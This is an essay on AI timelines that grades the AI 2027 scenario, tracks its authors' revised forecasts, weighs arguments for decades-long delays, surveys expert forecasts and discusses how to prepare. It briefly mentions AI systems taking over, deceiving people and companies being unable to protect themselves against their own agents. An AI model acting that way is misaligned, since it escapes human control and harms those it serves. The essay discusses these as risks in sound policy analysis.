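Marcus was right about research agents. *AI 2027* described an AI that was "great" at helping with AI research by late 2025, but the team now says the help was mostly with coding. Even in coding, a METR trial had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. But Marcus was wrong about how agents would develop next. He expected them to need years of debugging, but Claude Code became a large business within nine months of its release.

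The team checked its quantitative predictions by comparing real progress with progress in the story. A pace of 100% means that reality is on schedule, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. The story had SWE-bench scores rising 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but they rose only 2.5. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which the team rounds to about 65%. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team chose the lower figure because it thought the simple average gave computing power too much weight.

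Some of the scores depend as much on the grading method as on AI progress. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical fast run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times when measured against the mistaken curve the team had drawn and shared. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research scored very badly, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the story, as one of them explained in a comment at Second Thoughts.

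In August 2026 the team graded itself again and found a pace of 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. The team had dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and changed how it scored the speed-up of research, so the new result doesn't prove that AI had sped up since the first grading. Lifland and colleagues also list new misses. The Chinese government has not made AI a national priority to the extent it does in the story. American companies are less secure than in the story because they can't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents. A survey that the team had picked to measure public interest in AI showed no increase, although the team suspects it picked the wrong survey.

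An outside review of the AI 2027 scenario was more favorable than the forecasters' own, even though forecasters may be lenient when they grade themselves. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that progress was only about a month behind the scenario and judged its predictions for mid-2025 largely correct.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the story, which runs from April 2025 to the end of 2027, would take 51 months instead of 33 and finish in mid-2029. For its AGI of July 2027 to take twenty years instead of 27 months, the average pace would have to be about 11%. Marcus claims that the scenario is off by years and suggests that it may be off by decades, and the grading supports the claim more than the suggestion. But the grading covers only the opening of the story, which the forecasters trusted most, and a trend that holds for sixteen months can still stall before it reaches the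 hard part.

### The scenario of 2021

The best evidence that Kokotajlo can forecast is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI that he published in August 2021, before *AI 2027* and more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted models that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million and broad American limits on exports of AI chips. Williams, who has no stake in defending the scenario, thinks it has held up surprisingly well. Its political predictions were weaker. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on anything near that scale.

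He says he based the scenario almost entirely on intuition, without a formal model. In 2025, the team's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland didn't fully trust it and moved his own forecast to 2030. By the end of 2025, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. So the team's unaided judgement has a better record than its models, which is awkward because the team wants readers to be able to check its reasoning.

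Kokotajlo's success may still be partly luck, since he became well known partly because his scenario held up, while scenarios that failed were forgotten. If 200 people each wrote a detailed scenario and each had a 1% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%. Few people in 2021 wrote anything so specific, which makes luck less likely, but some of what he wrote may already have been common belief among the small group who followed language models closely. His predictions after people started paying attention are a better test. He got the direction right but expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

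### How the dates moved

The team has changed its dates repeatedly since April 2025. News reports often confuse the changes because the forecasts are for different milestones. Each row of the table lists a median forecast and its milestone.

| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
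| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

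The predicted dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. When Kokotajlo's median reached about 2030, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't come this decade. He added that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

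Newspapers reported much the same in January, and the AI Futures Project complained that several had compared the old most likely year with the new median. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, written for a Japanese technology site, 一色 (2026) made the same comparison and reported a delay of about four years, from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. 一色 had found *AI 2027* close to fortune-telling, but also admits having thought, when ChatGPT came out, that the excitement over it was overblown.

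Marcus was right that the dates had slipped a long way, but he treated the slip as evidence about AI, when it was mainly evidence about what Kokotajlo believed. If a later date from Kokotajlo counts in Marcus's favour, the earlier one from November 2026 must count against Marcus. It would be more consistent to give neither much weight and look at why the forecasters changed their minds. Kokotajlo's view also never matched Marcus's, because a median of December 2030 leaves a substantial chance of AGI before Trump leaves office in January 2029, which Marcus ruled out.

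### Learning, or a claim that cannot fail?

Without revision after a surprise, a forecast would mislead people, but it would also be useless if forecasters could always push it back. Their reasons for each change help us tell whether they are learning honestly or making excuses.

The forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 mostly because they corrected their own mistakes, some of which outside critics had already found. New facts about AI contributed little. With Lifland's inputs, the rebuilt model put a superhuman coder about five years later than the original forecast's trend method did. The AI Futures Project attributes roughly two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. It attributes another year to slower projected growth in chips and staff, and another to the need for computing power to run experiments. The last year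 comes from changes to other inputs, with only 0.6 years due to time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters expected.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed their timelines partly because new METR measurements persuaded them that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs.

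In December 2025 he wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be a reason to shorten his timelines, and growth of twofold or less a reason to lengthen them. He also thought progress on tests would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. Anthropic's revenue kept growing about tenfold a year and METR's trend stayed fast, so he shortened his timelines, as he had said he would. This is good evidence against the charge that the team would have shortened its timelines whatever happened.

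Kokotajlo's December forecast breaks one rule of good forecasting. If you expect to move your date earlier next month, you should move it today, because you already believe the reason for moving it. He wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next revision to be in that direction, but he kept his median where it was, citing caution and other considerations. By April his date for an automated coder was more than a year earlier. Zvi has a related complaint about the many people who changed their dates in November after METR reported on Anthropic. He thinks they were late to respond to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. He also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people have now overcorrected.

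The November revision also exposed a failure in the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the team inferred from METR's report. The superforecasters had similarly underestimated AI progress when they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. The comparison isn't exact, because a gold-medal score is a fact and the speed-up depends on METR's judgement. But if METR is right, the model greatly underestimated how much AI would speed up research, which it was built to predict. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion.

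Another change makes the forecasts harder to refute. Since August 2026, the team has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Before that, it had not made clear whether it allowed for government intervention, and some members had assumed there would be none. The new wording is more precise, but if companies or governments slow AI down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the team can say that its condition was not met, which may well be true. Testing the forecast would then require an estimate of how much the slowdown had delayed AI.

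Marcus deserves credit for his flat statement about Trump's term, which is much easier to prove wrong than his warning that we have more time "by years if not decades." AI companies' predictions can be just as hard to test. Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* points out that some of the company's statements seem to imply better than even odds and others don't. Redwood, which works on AI safety, expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. Its own, more modest forecast for early 2027 was that AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take one of an AI company's own research engineers a full working day. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, which is still below the success rate Redwood forecast.

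## What reasons are there to expect decades?

Even if Redwood's forecast for early 2027 fails, superintelligence could still arrive in 2029, so expecting it to take decades requires separate reasons. Marcus gave few for the "decades" in his "years if not decades", but other critics have offered more. Some of their reasons concern how hard it is to build very capable AI, while others concern only what happens afterwards, as companies and governments learn to use it. If only adoption is slow, a superintelligence could exist in 2028 while most offices in 2040 still work much as they do today.

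### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and one that changes society gradually because people and institutions adapt slowly. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, which they call their median outcome, but they give no probabilities.

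Their argument depends on separating steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads through society. Narayanan illustrates the steps with software in a slide presentation that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. The table lists his examples beside limits that the essay describes.

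| Step | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Some new knowledge comes only from experiments on people or institutions |
| Products | An AI code editor | Mistakes are costly, so developers can't let a product learn freely from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People have to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks |
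| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

Self-driving cars show why the step from method to product can be slow. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop. Better software could handle more realistic roads, driving on those roads produced better data, and the data improved the software. But this took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

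Many less dangerous jobs have a milder version of the same problem. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, separately in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy make it hard to share those lessons between firms.

The essay's example from medicine is a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had also looked at about 50 cases where software is used to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as by estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still used statistical techniques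 that are decades old.

These were narrow programs, and an AI with a good doctor's judgement would presumably notice that antibiotics come after the diagnosis. But a hospital could not know in advance that the AI had such judgement, so the hospital and the regulator would still want trials.

### How long electricity took

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. The economist Paul David found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics until about 1920, nearly 40 years later.

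Factory owners had practical reasons for adopting electricity slowly. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the factory around the production line. Workers needed more autonomy, so firms also had to hire and train people differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement beforehand, so industries had to find it by experiment.

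The history is good evidence that a useful technology can exist for decades before it transforms an economy. It isn't evidence of how long the technology takes to invent, since electric motors worked throughout those 40 years. The comparison also weakens as AI becomes more capable, because an advanced AI could help redesign the workplace, which an electric motor could not. It could plan the new workflow, write the software and train the staff. Entrepreneurs could also start new firms around AI, leaving existing firms to catch up or close.

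So far, people have adopted AI quickly, but most use it rarely. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that a computer was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for little or nothing. AI was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

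AI adoption by companies is also modest. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed answers to the same Census Bureau question showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace it would take almost ten years to reach 80%, although new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. The figures also count firms that use AI only to draft an occasional email.

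In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson now agreed with them about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. This fits both their theory and a short timeline, because forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect the biggest economic changes to come after AI has automated its own research, which had not happened by 2026.

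### Would slow adoption matter if research sped up?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the world, but they aren't estimating how long it will be before a machine outdoes the best humans. They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast therefore doesn't refute them. But because their argument holds at any speed of invention, it can't be used to predict when an invention will come. They don't claim that AI progress will stop, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea.

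The limits they describe are also weakest inside the companies that build AI. A hospital adopting a new tool has to protect patients and satisfy a regulator. An AI company can give its researchers a new model before releasing it, and those researchers already know how to use such tools and do nearly all their work on computers. By Anthropic's own count, Claude came to lead a quarter of its AI research within six months, much faster than factories adopted electricity. Slow diffusion may therefore delay AI's effects on hospitals and law firms by decades while barely delaying recursive self-improvement.

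Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system that designs brilliant medicines has no power over the drug supply unless someone puts it in charge of a factory. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. Whether that happens depends more on human choices than on technology. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears that China will catch up, and real companies face similar pressure to hand over control.

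Kapoor and Narayanan have since narrowed their claim a little. In May 2026, they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm with it. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse, so they look instead to stronger defences across society. That month they and three colleagues also examined Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work alone on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They accept that AI is improving but dispute what such feats mean for the economy.

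Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies catastrophic risks, describes another delay, between the arrival of a superintelligent system and its effects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) asked him what would happen if such a system emerged from a data centre. Ord compared it to an exceptionally bright new graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but Apple would not make it chief executive, because it would lack experience of running the company, the trust of colleagues, and the lessons of living through a business cycle. Ord guesses that gaining these would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

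Many copies of an AI could work in many firms and share what they learned, which would shorten the wait, but they couldn't gain experience of a recession before one happened. By the definition in *AI 2027*, a system that was worse than a good chief executive at running Apple would not count as superintelligent. Ord's delay could therefore hold back superintelligence in this strict sense for years. It would have less effect on a machine already superhuman at AI research, hacking or biology, since those skills depend less on knowing one company's culture.

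### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil, an economics and forecasting researcher formerly at Epoch AI, argues that the capability itself is a long way off. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home, within ten years. His median forecast was about 20 years.

Erdil first estimates the wages paid for jobs that people can do from home. About 60% of American output goes to wages, and these jobs account for 46% of those wages, or around $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, but Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He then asks when the AI industry's revenue will reach that level. He uses the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, because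 it publishes reliable figures every quarter.

If Nvidia's revenue had kept growing at its average rate, it would have reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose revenue doubled ten times in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. Nvidia's growth already seemed to be slowing. Since early 2023, its annualized revenue had risen by roughly the same amount each quarter, about $20 billion, so its percentage growth was falling.

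Growth has sped up since he wrote. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, almost $50 billion (106%) more than a year earlier. The table shows when revenue would reach $20 trillion, starting from that quarter's revenue and assuming the next doubling takes a year.

| What happens to growth after that | Time needed | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes a year | Just under 6 years | 2032 |
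| The growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil expects | About 16 years | 2042 |
| The growth rate halves with each doubling, so revenue rises in a straight line | About 50 years | Late 2070s |

Nvidia's growth has not slowed so far, although Erdil thought a slowdown was more likely. Even after a year of very fast growth, his forecast moves only from 2045 to 2042 if growth now starts to slow at the rate he expected. The forecast depends on whether the boom will fade, and his main evidence that it will is that earlier booms faded.

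Erdil also arrives at about 20 years by estimating how much computing AI would need to match the human workforce. He starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do best, compared with people, at tasks evolution didn't prepare us for. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many steps. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder work, until an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain, which he puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, which would match only four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years they will do about ten times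 as much computing as all human brains combined.

Earnings at the time were consistent with this picture. AI revenue was about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person, and that figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, even though the models had become far better.

Chips equivalent to four million brains are too few to do the world's office work, but they are plenty for one AI company. A system as efficient as the brain could do the thinking of 4,000 researchers on a thousandth of those chips, and a system a hundred times less efficient would need a tenth of them. Erdil's calculation therefore gives good reason to expect a long wait before AI does everyone's job, but little reason to expect one before the superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

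Erdil's case for a later date for that milestone depends on his other argument, that clever researchers can't get far without more chips for experiments and more real-world data. He adds that automating a researcher's job may be no easier than automating remote work in general, because real research is messy. He also thinks many important software improvements work only at large scale, so software progress would slow if growth in the supply of chips did. He admits that these arguments are "not very strong", but he still gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, software would improve ten times as fast for several months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled.

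METR's November report doesn't contradict that 10%, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, far short of ten times, and the company kept adding chips. But Erdil also wrote that he expected no substantial acceleration in AI software until AI had automated much of the economy. Most American firms still don't use AI, so that expectation was wrong if METR is right that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is the main cause. The cause is disputed, however. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano traced much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, without settling how much came from AI. If they are right, Erdil could be right that progress follows resources.

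Ord says Erdil's estimates have moved earlier since 2023. In early 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* still used Erdil's estimate of 2045 as the example of a long timeline.

### Can computing power keep growing this fast?

Ord's own reason to expect delay is that AI companies have been using up one-time sources of growth. They raised their budgets enormously, and chip makers switched existing production lines to AI chips. Once most of the suitable lines make AI chips, further growth has to wait for new factories.

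Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly argues that each tenfold increase in computing power will take longer than the one before. Investors might risk a few billion dollars on a hunch, but before spending hundreds of billions they will want to see what the last model earned. Larger projects also take longer to go from decision to completion.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, predicts that growth in the computation used to train AI models will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029. According to the post, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and by 2024 the leading companies were training on about 100,000 newer chips and using perhaps 15 times as much computation per model. At the slower rate, it would take 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT. The companies would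 also have no comparable new supply of human writing to train on, because they are already using what exists.

The delay to AI from a chip slowdown depends on whether better software can make up for it. If budgets stopped growing, but each year better algorithms cut the cost of training a given model by two-thirds and chips delivered 1.4 times as much computing for the same money, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 19 months.

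Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, challenge the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if growth in computing power slowed. In their model, spending on computing power also drives the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test ideas, so a slowdown in computing power slows algorithmic progress too. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the growth rates of time horizons and computing power rise and fall together, because both were steady from 2019 to 2025.

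Slower growth in computing power could delay AI progress considerably. The 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. A year of one person's work is about 2,000 hours, which is nine doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in three years. If computing power grew at a quarter of its present rate and time horizons slowed in proportion, each doubling would take 16 months, and it would take 12 years.

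But Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI can't drive an explosion in software progress without more chips. The forecasters and Erdil disagree about this very point, so the model can't be used to decide between them. In the model, a long delay requires that growth in computing power slows, that progress in algorithms depends on computing power, and that AI researchers can't break that dependence. If AI can find better algorithms with fewer experiments, the 12 years could shrink considerably.

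The timing of the slowdown also limits this argument. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies could still increase the computing they use for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the amount used for the earlier stage of training, and he knew they could afford another tenfold increase after that. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore not evidence against his prediction, and METR's finding of no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months covers little of the period he is worried about. If AI automates its own research in 2027, the slowdown will come too late to prevent it, but otherwise the wait could become much longer than the recent trend suggests.

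Ord also doubts that reinforcement learning will do as much for abilities that nobody can check quickly. He told Wiblin that an AI learning to run a profitable café the way models learn maths would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Faster AI research might lead to a way for AI to learn from far fewer cafés, as people do, but nobody has shown how. This is probably the best reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence in the strict sense, because it is about what AI can learn to do and would still hold however much AI improved at maths and coding.

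### Doubts about speed and scale

Williams, the blogger who thinks "the crazy AI people" are right about the direction of AI, calls sceptics who accept recent progress "responsible". These sceptics don't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stall, or suppose that human minds contain something no machine could copy. He counts Pinker and Narayanan among them and sympathises with their view.

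He divides the position the critics doubt into three predictions: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly lead to machines that surpass people at virtually every mental task, and that those machines will transform the world shortly afterwards. A person can doubt one of these and accept the others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from the history of electricity applies to the third prediction, and Erdil's argument about a shortage of chips for experiments applies to the first two.

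One of Williams's general reasons for doubt is that the forecast predicts the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years, and changes like that almost never happen. This is a sensible place to start, but it deserves less weight as evidence comes in. Someone who gives such a claim a 1% chance of being true should raise that to about 17% after seeing evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Whether METR's report and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are evidence that strong is a matter of judgement, and both would also be fairly likely if AI became very good at checkable work and then slowed down. The low starting probability also counts against change in the next few years much more than against change in general, so it doesn't favour 2050 over 2035.

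Williams says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that even the strongest would show only that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual. He wrote this on 22 November 2026, after METR's reports and the proof. He is one of the few sceptics to have taken that evidence into account, because the others gave their reasons before it existed.

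### What the surveys say

People who want a single number often turn to surveys, and some of these do give dates decades away.

| Source | Who answered | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
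| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | About 1,800 online forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | About 1,900 online forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |

The rows concern different milestones, so they can't settle an argument about superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding one, requiring AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Earlier AI Impacts surveys asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical work such as plumbing. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, often uses much lower bars. One of its questions defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that forecasters gave this a 95% chance by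 2040, but argues that passing exams tells us little about whether a machine can do a professional's job.

The 2050 figure is the midpoint only for futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the date with even odds overall is later. The experts on this panel are therefore more sceptical than they appear from the 2050 figure alone, though the institute suspects that they underestimate progress.

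A median also hides how unsure people are. Ord reports that the ranges researchers gave in the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys together ran from a few years to centuries. His own median for AI that could take over the world and would double the speed of scientific progress is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, but he gave a 24% chance that it would not arrive before 2037. People with long and short timelines may agree that both 2028 and 2045 are realistic, and disagree only about which is more likely.

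Long timelines have also become shorter. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who pointed out that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Many of them now say 10 or 20 years. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five.

All the surveys in the table came before METR's November report. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave their answers almost two years earlier, when the best AI could do software tasks of under an hour about half the time. METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward, and survey respondents might well give earlier dates too if asked again now. Their dates might also barely change, because they are as late as 2050 in large part due to work that METR did not measure.

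## How should people prepare when the date is unknown?

A government that reads these surveys still doesn't know whether it has two years or thirty, and it has to choose its policies anyway. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor want it to start work that takes a long time to produce results. The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to stop first. Some preparations are useful whatever the date, but others would do little good, or even harm, if their supporters are wrong about the date.

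### What would the decades be for?

Since 2017, Marcus has called for a huge international research effort on AI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He wants it to focus on safety and to develop new kinds of AI that are easier to understand. Engineers can read every number inside one of today's language models and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Marcus says attempts to align such systems have "thus far yielded little fruit".

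The Large Hadron Collider first ran in 2008, 14 years after CERN's member states approved it. An AI laboratory wouldn't need a 27-kilometre tunnel, but it would have to find a method that works, which nobody can schedule, and then persuade companies to switch to it. If someone builds a superintelligent language model in 2028, a more transparent kind of AI in 2040 will come too late to help. People who expect the earlier date would therefore rather study the models that already exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls those models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

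In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting in advance so that accidents and attacks do less damage. They sort the possible measures into four groups.

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protect society in general | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Build knowledge and institutions | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules, international cooperation |
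| Defend against particular dangers | Early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for people who defend software |
| Spread AI and control over it widely | Open models, competition between companies, several regulators instead of one |

They expect all of these measures to help whatever happens, except spreading AI widely, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. Some could be quick, since a legislature can protect whistleblowers with one short law. But a ministry with no AI experts can't hire and train enough of them in a few months, and a country whose newspapers have collapsed will need much longer than that to rebuild its press.

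The European Union's AI Act gives a rough measure of how long new rules take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for models that can do many different jobs. The Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had delayed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. That is between six and a half and seven and a half years after the proposal. A law proposed in December 2026 that moved at the same speed would take full effect in 2033 or 2034.

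Lawmakers can move faster than this. The EU chose to postpone these duties, and other parts of the Act took effect earlier. Still, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

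### What does a late start cost?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that a distant danger can still call for early work. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that if people detected a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, they wouldn't wait until it was closer to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. Russell's argument therefore applies even if superintelligence is decades away, provided that preparation takes a long time.

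With AI, nobody knows the date of impact. A simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose that superintelligence, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance p of arriving in any given year. A programme that finishes n years from now is in time with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A ten-year programme finishes in ten years if it begins now and in fifteen if it begins five years from now.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Median wait | In time if begun now | In time if begun in five years |
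|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 34 years | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | About 14 years | 60% | 46% |
| 20% | About 3 years | 11% | 4% |

Someone who accepts the 2% figure expects to wait decades, but a ten-year programme started today would still have an 18% chance of finishing too late. Waiting five years to start lowers the chance of success at every rate. The loss in percentage points is largest at 5%, because at 20% a ten-year programme will probably be too late whenever it starts. Someone who accepts the 20% figure should look for a shorter programme, since a three-year one begun now would have a 51% chance of finishing in time.

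The best objection to starting early is that work done before the technology exists may be useless. Amodei thinks proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense for this reason. Nobody could say what they would do with the extra time, because the models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The trouble ChatGPT caused for the drafters of the AI Act supports his view, at least for rules that describe a particular technology.

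Early work can be inefficient and still be worth doing. Suppose that research in the first five years is only half as useful as later research. A programme that needs ten years of fully useful work would then take twelve and a half. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the programme has a 53% chance of finishing first, compared with 60% if the early work were fully useful and 46% if it started five years later. Waiting would be just as good only if the early work were worthless. Much of the preparation also doesn't depend on the details of the models. Officials can learn how to inspect a data centre before they know exactly what will be running in it.

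Waiting does bring information. Suppose the yearly chance of superintelligence is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. If five years pass without it, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises to 73%, and a government could sensibly relax a little. But it would learn the same thing if it spent those five years preparing.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not trust any of these percentages. They argue that a good estimate of risk needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have, and that we have neither for AI risk. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know which row of the table is true. The case for starting to prepare still holds, because delay does some harm in every row. But the amount of harm depends on the row, so without knowing which one is true, it is hard to say how much money to spend or how much freedom to give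 up.

### Pause, slow down or carry on?

Starting now isn't enough if the work takes ten years and superintelligence arrives in one, so people with the shortest timelines want to delay AI. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

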